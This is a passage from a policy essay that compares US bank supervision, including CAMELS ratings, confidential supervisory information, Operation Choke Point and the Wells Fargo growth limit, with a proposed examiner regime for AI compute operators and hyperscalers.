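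These rules give the government little leverage over a data center in Virginia or Texas, because a US company does not need an export licence to buy chips for use in the United States. The government would have to offer domestic hyperscalers something else.

### Other things a government could offer

**Federal land.** In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for AI data centers. Leases would have required tenants to meet security standards and to have models developed on the sites evaluated for national-security risks. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which also offers federal land but doesn't require the evaluations. The Energy Department has picked four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. A government could write a right of inspection into a lease,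 which can last for decades. But hyperscalers already build on private land, and one that disliked the terms would keep doing so.

The same order speeds up federal environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. Delays of even months matter in this industry, so a company might promise a lot to avoid them. But once the company has its permit and has built the data center, the government has already given the benefit it had to offer.

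**A faster grid connection** is probably the strongest offer, because waiting for power often delays new sites. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked federal electricity regulators to consider faster connections for large users that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is short of power. Trading obligations for power is therefore already a respectable idea. Accepting examiners would be a bigger obligation, with no obvious link to the grid. Utilities and state regulators also control much of the process, and a company can go around them by generating its own power, as xAI partly did with gas turbines at its Memphis site.

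**Limits on liability.** Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident, and nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site. The cap was valuable because investors could easily foresee lawsuits. It is much less clear that a court would hold a compute operator responsible for a model its customer trained, so limiting liability would be worth little unless lawmakers first made operators liable. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, who also supported Custodia in court, would have given AI developers, not compute operators, some legal protection in exchange for publishing technical information.

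Cloud companies need approval under a program called FedRAMP before federal agencies can put data on their services. An independent assessor checks the service, and the company must then keep reporting on its security for as long as it holds the approval. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have all accepted this, which is the best evidence that hyperscalers will accept continuing scrutiny at home in return for business. But the scrutiny covers only the services they offer to the government, which they can run in separate data centers. Losing government customers would hurt a cloud company, but far less than losing access to payments would hurt a bank.

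### Whether a hyperscaler would take the deal

A hyperscaler probably wouldn't accept examiners in return for any one of these benefits. It could refuse and lose some time, some sites or some revenue, while its existing data centers kept running. The smaller neoclouds might be more willing, since they have less money to build their own power supply and less political influence.

A bundle of benefits would be more attractive, particularly if it gave the company access to electricity a year earlier. The government would still need to withhold some benefits so that the company had a continuing reason to cooperate. For example, it could make each new block of grid capacity depend on the company's last examination. This incentive would weaken if the company stopped growing.

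Chips are the one input that is as hard to replace as a master account. Congress could forbid companies to buy more than a certain number for use in the United States unless they accept examiners. Google designs its own chips, so the law would have to cover those as well as purchases from Nvidia. Companies would then get little in return for accepting supervision, since they can already get chips without it.

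Bank law also relies on compulsion. Since 1933 it has been a federal crime to run a business taking deposits without examination by a state or federal authority. The privileges of a charter make supervision worth accepting, and they give banks a reason to defend the system, as the American Bankers Association did against Custodia. But a company willing to give up deposit insurance to avoid examiners still may not open as a bank. A government that wanted examiners in every large domestic data center would probably need a similar prohibition.

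## How examiners grade a bank: the CAMELS ratings and their 2026 revision

Congress requires federal examiners to fully examine most insured banks at least once every 12 months. Small banks in good condition can wait 18 months, and Congress widened that exception in 2026. Regulators expect as many as 188 community banks to qualify as a result (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). At a small bank, a team works through the files for a few weeks and leaves, while examiners at the largest banks work there year-round.

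### A year at a large bank

Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described the routine in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015). Each of the largest firms had its own team of supervisors, who worked with specialists in subjects such as credit and liquidity. The Federal Reserve has since planned deep staff cuts, but the basic steps are probably similar.

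The team starts by listing what it thinks could go wrong at the bank. It then plans which of those risks to examine that year and adds any topics the Federal Reserve wants checked at every large firm.

Much of the work after that is monitoring. The bank files standard reports on its loans, capital and funding, and the very largest firms report on their cash positions every business day. Supervisors also read what the bank's managers read, such as internal risk reports and papers for board meetings. They meet those managers regularly, from the heads of business lines up to the chief executive. The reports and meetings help them find out about a new product or a sudden resignation before the next examination.

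A targeted review goes deeper into one subject. If the team is worried about loans on office buildings, it asks for the bank's lending policies and a list of the loans, then reads the files for a sample of them. Examiners check whether the bank verified the borrower's income and whether its own grade for each loan looks right. They question the staff, discuss their conclusions with other supervisors and write to the bank. If the letter contains a "matter requiring attention", the bank must correct the problem. It sends back a plan with dates, and examiners later check that the fix works.

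Supervisors also run "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask several banks the same questions at once. Comparing the answers makes it much easier to judge whether one bank's practice is unusual. This would be hard to copy in an industry where five companies own most of the computing power, because there are so few firms to compare.

At the end of the cycle, the team gives the bank's directors a report of its findings, along with the grades, which the bank must keep secret.

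### Six grades and a composite

American supervisors have used a common rating system since 1979. It comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), on which the federal banking agencies and state supervisors sit. Examiners give each bank a grade from 1 (best) to 5 on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the bank has enough capital for the risks it takes |
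| Asset quality | How likely its loans and investments are to go bad, and how carefully it made them |
| Management | How well directors and executives identify and control risk |
| Earnings | Whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank |
| Liquidity | Whether it could meet its obligations if funding dried up |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much a change in interest rates or other prices would hurt it |

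FFIEC (1996) added the last component and put more weight on risk management throughout the system, particularly in the management grade. The 2026 revision partly reverses that shift toward risk management.

Examiners then choose a composite rating, also from 1 to 5. Under the 1996 text, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System*, they weigh each component by its importance at that bank instead of averaging them. A bank with a 3 for management, a 1 for liquidity and a 2 for every other component averages exactly 2, but an examiner who thinks its managers are losing control of a fast-growing business could justify a composite of 3.

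There are loose limits. A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than 3, and one with a composite of 3 should have none worse than 4. FFIEC (2026) set out the following meanings in its May proposal:

| Composite | Condition | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses at most | Informal and limited |
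| 3 | Some concern, but failure appears unlikely | More than normal supervision, perhaps an enforcement action |
| 4 | Failure is a distinct possibility | A formal enforcement action in most cases |
| 5 | Failure is highly probable | Continuing attention, and the bank needs outside help at once |

The line between a 2 and a 3 matters most in practice, because a bank rated 3 or worse starts to lose things it wants.

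### What a poor grade costs

A bank with a worse rating pays more for deposit insurance. Under the FDIC's schedule for 2023, an established bank with less than $10 billion in assets and a composite rating of 1 or 2 paid a base rate of 5 to 18 cents a year for every $100 of its assessment base, which is roughly its liabilities. With a composite of 4 or 5, the range was 18 to 32 cents. For a bank with $2 billion of liabilities, the difference between the lowest and highest rates was $5.4 million a year. The formula for these banks also uses the component grades, with the largest weights, 25% each, on capital and management.

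Poor grades also make it harder for a bank to grow. By law, a bank counts as "well managed" only if its composite and management grades are both satisfactory, which means 1 or 2. Without that status, a banking group needs regulators' permission for some new activities and acquisitions that otherwise wouldn't require it. Regulators are also less likely to approve a merger. A management grade of 3 can therefore limit a bank's growth even if its composite is still 2.

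Banks appear to change their behavior after a downgrade. The FFIEC cites a 2017 study by Paul Kupiec, Yan Lee and Claire Rosenfeld, who found substantially slower loan growth at downgraded banks after trying to control for other causes. The council treats this partly as a drawback, since a downgrade over paperwork could deprive sound borrowers of credit. But a supervisor would want slower lending from a bank that had been lending badly.

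### A separate rating for the largest groups

CAMELS grades apply to the bank itself. The Federal Reserve separately rates holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets on three areas: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each area receives one of four grades, which from best to worst are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". The Federal Reserve does not combine these into a composite grade.

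Until January 2026, a group lost its "well managed" status if it received a single "deficient-1". In the Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, the Board argued that the status should go to firms with enough financial and operational strength to stay sound under stress. A group now keeps the status with one "deficient-1" if its other two grades are acceptable, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers*. A "deficient-2" still creates a presumption that the Board will take formal enforcement action.

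The change followed a complaint from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. She said in June 2025 that two-thirds of these large firms had been rated unsatisfactory in the first half of 2024, although the vast majority met every expectation for capital and liquidity. By mid-2026 the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, according to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026). Some banks may have improved, but a firm whose only failing grade was a "deficient-1" for governance became "well managed" in January without changing anything, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

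### The argument over management grades

The mismatch Bowman described is also central to the dispute over CAMELS. Banks complain that the management grade is subjective and that examiners use it as a catch-all for anything they dislike. Examiners can defend a low capital grade with figures, but showing why a board's oversight deserves a 3 rather than a 2 is much harder.

They also object to double counting. If a bank has weak controls on its lending, examiners may lower its asset quality grade, then lower its management grade for allowing the weakness, so the composite counts one problem twice. Comptroller Gould has raised the same concern, as Jauquet, Denson and colleagues (2026) note in *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated*. Some in the industry want to drop the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load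 On 'Camels'*.

The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025, and their results suggest that the management grade influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. This is hardly surprising, because under the 1996 text, examiners are supposed to give management "special consideration". The results don't show that the weight was excessive. If banks usually fail because of weak management, the management grade should have more influence than the others.

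The council's May proposal moved a good way toward the banks' position. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) describes the narrower management component as central to the proposal, which would also delete the "special consideration" sentence. Examiners would generally give management a 3 or worse only if poor risk management had created "material financial risk", though unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant lawbreaking could still justify a 3. They could consider factors beyond those listed only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had evolved, and they would have to explain why.

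The council also proposed to drop three existing factors: management's depth and succession plans, its willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs, and its responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. The third may be the most important, because the prospect of a lower management grade was one reason for banks to follow supervisors' non-binding advice. The proposal would weaken that incentive.

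*Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors warned the council that the phrase "material financial risk" was legally ambiguous. The council treats information systems as a "specialty" review, and findings from such reviews would affect the main grades only if they met a similar test. If a profitable bank with plenty of capital had poor computer security, an examiner could argue that a break-in might cause large losses, and the bank could reply that it had not lost any money. A data center's examiners would often have this argument, because the main worry there is theft or misuse, not insolvency.

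The case for keeping the management grade influential is that bad management usually comes before poor financial results, since bad loans can look fine for years. Clifford Rossi, a former bank risk executive who teaches at the University of Maryland, thinks regulators would miss clear signs of future trouble if they scrutinized management less (Rossi 2026, *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*). Silicon Valley Bank fits this view, since the Federal Reserve lowered its governance rating for the bank's parent company about seven months before the bank collapsed.

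The FFIEC acknowledged that banks might neglect practices that no longer affected their grades, and that problems could cost more to fix if left until later. It expected these costs to be modest but did not quantify them.

*In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) proposes that examiners keep grading management, but that regulators and other interested parties agree on what evidence and metrics to use. That would answer part of the banks' complaint. It would also let banks tailor their behavior to look good on those metrics, as they did with the 364-day credit lines.

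### Whether the ratings predict failure

The grades are only worth arguing about if they contain information. They seem to, though the information goes out of date quickly.

The best recent evidence comes from *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, which found that supervisors anticipated most failures. The FFIEC cites the paper as evidence that the existing ratings have predicted failures better than balance-sheet figures alone, even though it was proposing to change those ratings.

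Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery tested whether supervisors' assessments, bond ratings or share prices best predicted changes in the later performance of large bank holding companies, using data from around 1990. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that the other lacked. But overall the supervisors were much less accurate than either the bond or the stock market, except perhaps when they had inspected the company recently. Most banks have no traded shares or bonds to use instead. Amazon and Microsoft have both, but their share prices would reveal little about whether someone could steal a model from their data centers.

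Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery and colleagues (2001) looked at the prices of banks' bonds before and after examinations. They found that examiners uncovered information about a bank's safety that took several more months to show up in bond prices.

Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther tested how quickly examiners' ratings become outdated by comparing them with a statistical model that used only public accounting data. Once a rating was more than about six months old, the model was usually better at predicting the bank failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s. A bank examined every 18 months may therefore spend most of the cycle with a rating that is less useful than the model, although supervisors can change a rating between full examinations. A yearly rating for a compute operator would probably have the same problem.

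A poor rating also does not mean that a bank will soon fail. At the end of 2010 the FDIC counted 884 "problem" banks, meaning those with a composite of 4 or 5. Only 92 insured banks failed in 2011, so about nine in ten of the problem banks did not fail that year. Some of the low ratings may have been false alarms. Others may have been accurate warnings that look wrong in hindsight because they led supervisors to force repairs that saved the bank. Ratings can also look more accurate than they are, because the officials who rate a bank influence when it closes.

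These studies mostly test overall ratings, so they can't settle whether the management grade deserves its weight. That would require checking whether banks with good financial grades but poor management grades later did worse than banks with good grades throughout. The agencies hold the confidential ratings needed for that test, but in the proposal they reported how strongly the management grade had influenced the overall rating, not how well it had predicted trouble.

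### The final version of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced the final revisions, the first comprehensive update in 30 years. They tie composite and component grades more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. Management remains one of the six components, although there were banks that wanted to abolish it. Commenters had also asked for a separate technology grade, an idea Jauquet and colleagues had reported in July, but the revisions do not add one.

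The announcement is much less clear about the management grade. It doesn't mention the "special consideration" sentence or the three factors that the council had proposed to drop, and it doesn't define material financial risk. The direction is the same as in May, but the proposed wording may have changed.

The council can only recommend the new system, so each agency has to adopt it separately. Gould welcomed the revisions and said the OCC would issue its own proposal shortly, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). Until the OCC finishes that process, its examiners will use the old ratings. If another agency moves first, two similar banks could temporarily get different grades for the same weakness because one has a national charter and the other a state charter.

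Practice at national banks may change before the formal rules do. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far they can require banks to review past conduct (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An examiner at Erebor can still mark its managers down for ignoring a recommendation, but probably has less scope to make one.

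## Confidential supervision and the dispute over closed bank accounts

American banks, including Erebor, may not tell customers their CAMELS ratings. Ratings, examination reports and letters between a bank and its examiners are "confidential supervisory information", which the bank can show to outsiders only in a few situations or with its regulator's permission. The main exception is formal enforcement orders, which the agencies generally have to publish.

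### What the secrecy covers

The Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, anything derived from them, and documents that a bank writes for the Federal Reserve's use. The OCC's current rule treats such information as the agency's property, but in August 2026 the OCC proposed to claim less of it as its own. Under the proposal, for example, a business plan would be confidential in the OCC's files but usually not on the bank's own computers (OCC, 2026).

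An examiner who leaks confidential supervisory information can go to prison. For anyone else who discloses it, the agencies have relied on the general law against stealing government property. Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, finds this theft theory much less convincing. In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, he points out that the theory covers even documents that a bank produced itself and wants to release. The OCC now plans to delete the reference to criminal penalties from its rules, partly because recent court decisions have made it unclear when prosecutors could use the law. The OCC could still refer an extreme case to the Justice Department.

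The secrecy extends to lawsuits. Shareholders suing a bank might want its examination reports as evidence, but the agency can withhold them by claiming an examiner's privilege. Only the agency can waive the privilege, though a judge can override it for good cause. The privilege comes from court decisions rather than an act of Congress, and Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* finds that many of the secrecy traditions lack a solid basis in federal law.

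### Runs, candor and the case for openness

The older reason for secrecy is the fear of bank runs. The tradition dates from a time when panics were frequent and a rumor could set off a run. Deposit insurance has weakened this argument, but uninsured depositors can still lose money, and they can now withdraw their deposits within hours.

The other reason for keeping supervision confidential is that it encourages candor. Examiners learn a lot from what managers volunteer, and managers would volunteer less if they expected it to become public. The OCC argues that examiners would also hold back criticism if publishing it could drive away a bank's customers.

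Conti-Brown thinks the agencies have given these reasons far too much weight. Examiners may know that a bank is cheating its customers when the customers don't. In June 2023, 18 large banks had 221 supervisory findings outstanding, up from 157 a year earlier, according to Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024), but investors and other outsiders couldn't tell which banks had the most. Historians also have trouble getting records. Agency lawyers have refused to give Conti-Brown some that are over a hundred years old, and the agencies have destroyed others.

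As a result, the public mostly sees supervision after it has failed. The Federal Reserve released many of its papers on Silicon Valley Bank after it collapsed, but the FDIC did not do the same for the two other large banks that failed that spring. Tarullo describes lopsided oversight, in which banks notice when examiners are too harsh but the public can't see when they are too lenient. An agency head can therefore tell staff to be more lenient without changing any published rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation".

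Conti-Brown's most radical option is to abolish the secrecy. He also suggests publishing ratings or redacted reports, or at least keeping every record and releasing it after some years. The OCC has proposed to release most records on request after 25 years, which would help historians but not depositors. Tarullo expects only modest benefits from publishing more. Publication wouldn't reveal problems that examiners missed, and examiners might move their criticism into conversations that leave no record.

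### From payday lenders to crypto firms

Secrecy can also hide harsh supervision from the people it hurts. A bank knows when an examiner has pressured it and can complain to the agency or to Congress, but a customer whose account is closed as a result may receive only a letter saying so.

Critics say officials used Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013, to pressure banks into closing accounts. Prosecutors investigated banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Republican staff of a House committee argued in 2014 that the real aim was to cut off lawful businesses that officials disliked, such as payday lenders. The FDIC had made this easier to believe by publishing a list of high-risk merchants in 2011 that included ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation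 in 2017.

The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played a minor part in the operation, and found no evidence that examiners had used the list to target banks. But some bankers had taken the list as a hint to drop the merchants it covered. A second, harsher report in 2016 found that senior FDIC officials had pushed banks to stop making legal loans against expected tax refunds.

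The dispute resumed over crypto. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks, asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activities. The letters became public after a lawsuit backed by the crypto exchange Coinbase, and the FDIC released more documents in February 2025. The documents show that banks waited months for answers and were given no end date for the pause. However, most of the letters concern services that the banks themselves wanted to offer, so they are much weaker evidence that examiners told banks to close crypto companies' ordinary accounts. Examiners could still have given that instruction by phone rather than in writing.

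Examiners who wanted a bank to drop a customer could cite "reputation risk", the danger that public disapproval would hurt the bank. The best figures on how often they cited it are in the OCC and FDIC's *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). In 2017, about a quarter of the OCC's findings known as "matters requiring attention" listed reputation as a concern. The share fell to 15% by 2024 and was slightly higher in President Trump's first term than under President Biden. Reputation was the primary concern in at most about 2% of findings. The figures don't show how many findings involved a customer, and they leave out anything an examiner only said aloud.

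Nobody knows how many accounts banks closed because of pressure from supervisors. The FDIC said it lacked the information to count the cases at the banks it supervises. Banks also have their own reasons to refuse customers, such as fraud losses or the cost of anti-money-laundering checks. In December 2025 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, but a bank's policy doesn't show whether an examiner prompted it.

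### The 2025 order and the rules that followed

The OCC and the FDIC stopped examining banks for reputation risk in early 2025. In August, President Trump signed an executive order describing Operation Choke Point as "well-documented and systemic". He told regulators to remove reputation risk from their manuals and to look for banks that had turned customers away for political or religious reasons. By contrast, the OCC's own economic analysis described "isolated episodes" in which regulators "allegedly" pressured banks.

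In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC made the change binding. Their examiners may not criticize a bank over reputation risk, even informally. They also may not encourage a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular. The rule covers spoken remarks, lower grades and refused applications. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026).

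The agencies argue that they are giving up very little. The OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for CAMELS ratings. Some commenters replied that loss of reputation caused the 2023 bank failures. But depositors were worried about those banks' finances, and the rule still lets examiners act on that kind of worry. The OCC also used a program to score how subjective its examiners' wording was, and texts mentioning reputation scored higher. This is weak evidence, because a finding can use subjective wording and still be correct.

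Examiners can still enforce sanctions and money-laundering law, which could give them another excuse to pressure banks. The rule forbids using money-laundering concerns as a pretext, and the agencies say they will look for signs of this, such as weak justifications, different treatment of similar banks, or an action that shuts a group out of banking completely.

The larger weakness is that the customer can't find out what happened. Customers can complain through an agency's website, but they have no right to see what the examiner told the bank. Commenters suggested that banks report account closures and give customers written reasons, but the agencies replied that this was outside the rule's scope. The OCC's disclosure proposal would let banks share confidential information with affiliates, contractors, possible merger partners and several other groups without asking first. Simpson Thacher's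 *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists all of these groups, which do not include customers who have lost accounts.

### Secrecy without depositors

An examiner inside a compute operator would see who rents the chips, learn trade secrets such as how the operator designs its data centers, and find out where its security is weak. Some of this clearly has to stay secret, but the fear of runs is a poor reason for secrecy. A customer alarmed by a bad grade would have to find thousands of spare chips elsewhere before leaving, and the operator would still own its data centers. A heavily indebted neocloud might lose its lenders, but any company that has to disclose bad news faces that risk.

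Examiners of compute operators would also need candor, since they would depend on what engineers are willing to tell them. George (2020), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also gives reasons for confidentiality that don't involve depositors. Examiners see customers' data and proprietary information, and they record weaknesses in critical systems. For compute operators, the last of these is the strongest reason, because publishing an unfixed weakness would help thieves steal a model. Once the operator has fixed the weakness, that reason mostly no longer applies.

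The supervisor's own files would also attract hackers. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had broken into its email and read sensitive information about banks. The FDIC (2026) and the other federal bank regulators have since agreed that examiners can review highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. They also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours. Compute examiners could likewise review network diagrams and customer lists at the operator's site. This would make it harder to compare operators, or to check later what an examiner had seen, so the operator should have to keep a sealed copy of the material for the inspector general.

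Totals like those for the 18 large banks would be of little use with only five hyperscalers, since people would try to guess which company had the problems. A compute supervisor could publish information about each operator on a schedule instead:

| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Formal orders | At once, leaving out details of unfixed weaknesses |
| Overall grade | After the operator has had about six months to fix problems |
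| Security findings | In general terms, once the operator has fixed them |
| Full examination reports | After about five years, with customers' names and trade secrets removed |

Operators would probably fight harder over grades the public could see. Tarullo's worry about unrecorded conversations also applies, so examiners should have to log any request they make by phone or in a meeting.

### Cutting off an AI company

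Operation Choke Point did limited damage partly because the targeted firms could switch banks. A study by Kunal Sachdeva and colleagues, which the OCC and FDIC cite, found evidence that pressured banks cut lending to these firms or dropped them as customers. The firms then borrowed from other banks on similar terms. The OCC notes that the harm could have been greater if regulators had pressured more banks.

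An AI company would have far fewer alternatives. Anthropic depends mainly on Amazon and Google, so an official who wanted to hurt it would need to influence only two companies. No other operator is likely to have enough idle chips to replace theirs.

Banning a category like reputation risk wouldn't solve this. Bank regulators could drop reputation risk because they considered it marginal to their work, but a compute supervisor would exist largely to worry about what customers do. It would sometimes be right to demand that an operator cut off a customer, for instance one secretly training a dangerous model for a buyer under sanctions. But the government could use the same power against a company whose politics it disliked and cite security as the reason.

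The safeguard therefore has to be in the procedure. Examiners could report their concerns about a customer to their own agency, but would not be allowed to suggest to the operator, even in conversation, that it drop or limit that customer. Only a senior official could require that, through a written order that gave reasons, and the customer would get a copy. In an emergency the order could take effect immediately but would lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. If telling the customer would ruin a criminal investigation, the judge could delay the notice.

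The customer also needs its own right of appeal. The OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) proposes new procedures for challenging supervisors' decisions, but an operator under pressure might rather lose one customer than quarrel with its examiner. The customer's appeal should go to a court, because the agency's leaders may share an examiner's bias. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to fire the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, and it would probably also apply to a new compute regulator. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) bars officials from coercing companies into punishing someone else's speech, but a customer can use that rule only if it learns about the pressure.

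Operators would have to be free to tell a customer about any government request to limit its access, which is the opposite of the banking rule. This would also protect customers from the operators. Google and Microsoft sell AI models that compete with those of companies renting their chips. If either cut off a rival and hinted that examiners had asked for it, the rival would have no way to check unless such requests had to be made by written order, which it could ask to see.

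## Penalties short of closure: Wells Fargo's growth limit

The early OCC could punish a bank only by closing it, so it often did nothing. The FDIC had much the same problem when it began in the 1930s. It could end a bank's deposit insurance, but depositors would then leave and the bank would probably close anyway.

In 1966 Congress gave the agencies the power to issue orders and to remove officials responsible for serious misconduct. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added fines. Tarullo points out that the agencies can also penalize banks indirectly, because banks need their approval for mergers. Banks are often much more diligent about fixing problems when a merger is awaiting approval.

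### The ladder of penalties

Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, has been through almost every step. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, traces much of this history using about 330,000 pages of records from the bank, its directors and its regulators.

| Step | What it does | At Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Tells the bank privately to correct a problem | Five in one OCC letter, June 2015 |
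| Memorandum of understanding | Records a private agreement to fix listed problems | With the Federal Reserve, November 2013 |
| Consent order | Publicly binds the bank to terms it has accepted | Five in 2016 and 2018 |
| Fine | Takes money from the bank or an individual | $185 million in 2016, $1 billion in April 2018 |
| Removal | Bars a person from banking | Former chief executive John Stumpf, 2020 |
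| Limit on activities | Stops growth or forces the bank out of a business | Growth limit, 2018–2025 |
| Loss of insurance or charter | In effect closes the bank | Never used |

Regulators can skip steps or combine them. If a bank refuses to consent to an order, the agency has to bring charges and offer a hearing. It can issue a temporary order in the meantime if waiting would probably cause insolvency or serious losses.

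Supervisors did not always use these powers. In the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, they let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping the lenders would recover. Choosing to delay action on a known problem is called forbearance. In 1991 Congress tried to limit it with "prompt corrective action", which ties penalties to a bank's capital. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and the law restricts its dividends and growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership, where the FDIC takes it over to sell it or wind it down.

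Regulators cannot easily ignore these triggers, but the triggers depend on capital, which often falls only after a bank is already in trouble. They did not force regulators to act before Washington Mutual failed in 2008 or Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Regulators could not use them against Wells Fargo either, because it had plenty of capital.

### Years of private warnings

Wells Fargo's managers wanted the average customer to hold eight of the bank's products, twice as many as before. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts and ordered cards without asking the customers. After an outside review, the bank estimated that 3.5 million accounts were unauthorized and had led to about $6.1 million in wrongful fees.

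The OCC had early warnings. In 2009 it told the bank to build a company-wide system for tracking complaints, but the bank failed to do so properly for more than seven years. In 2010 the OCC and senior managers at the bank discussed about 700 employee complaints of cheating on sales targets, but the OCC did not require an investigation. It did not review sales practices across the bank until May 2015, after the city of Los Angeles had sued. The first public orders over the fake accounts came in September 2016, from the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law at large banks.

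The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, had also been writing private letters. In its 2013 memorandum, the Fed gave the company's board 60 days to submit a plan for managing risk. The Fed rejected the first version and approved another in December 2014, nearly a year late. A year later, it told the company that the remaining flaws were problems of culture and structure that "further documentation cannot solve". In October 2016 it downgraded several of its risk management assessments, but left the overall rating unchanged because it saw no similar weakness in how the company handled financial risk.

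### The 2018 order

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, put at $1.95 trillion in assets. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* calls the action unprecedented. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), so the limit could leave customers largely unaffected. The company also agreed to replace four directors.

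To grow again, Wells Fargo had to submit two plans within 60 days, one to improve board oversight and one to manage compliance and operational risk. Once the Federal Reserve accepted both, the company had to carry them out and have an independent firm review the results to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.

Wells Fargo (2018) was confident it would meet these terms. The outside review was originally due by September 30, 2018, according to Retail Banker International. In March 2020 the company still had no acceptable plan. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee found that the bank was no closer to complying with its various orders when chief executive Tim Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016. Staff from both parties blamed a lack of expertise inside the bank and too much reliance on consultants, and their agreement makes this explanation more credible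 than either report would alone.

The Federal Reserve loosened the limit once. Its *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) let Wells Fargo make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses without counting them toward the limit. The bank had to give its fees from those loans to the Treasury or a charity, so the change helped the borrowers without rewarding Wells Fargo.

Banking Dive reported that the Federal Reserve approved an overhaul plan in about 2021. The Federal Reserve removed the growth limit on May 30, 2025, and announced this on June 3. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the repairs had taken nearly a decade.

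### What the limit cost

The bank first expected the limit to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. By 2020, missed profits had reached $4 billion, according to an estimate reported by Banking Dive. By early 2025, the total was more than $36 billion by one measure, according to Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*. That total is many times the fines and averages about $5 billion a year.

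These figures depend on guesses about how fast the bank would have grown without the limit. The $4 billion estimate is based on growth at the industry average, which may be too high for a bank that had just lost much of its customers' trust. But *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* finds that other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo barely grew.

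The limit hurt Wells Fargo more at some times than at others. In the second quarter of 2020, the bank's net interest income fell by 18%, and its finance chief thought the fall might have been half as large without the limit (InvestmentNews, *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*). In late 2023, when demand for loans was weaker, chief executive Charlie Scharf said the limit was "not a material limitation" for the time being (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*).

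### Why it took seven years

The company spent roughly three years getting a plan approved and four years carrying it out and proving that it worked. The first delay was mostly the company's fault. It earned about $22 billion in 2017, and its early estimate of the growth limit's cost was less than 2% of that. The board even gave Sloan a $2 million bonus for 2018. The limit put serious pressure on the company only as rivals pulled ahead.

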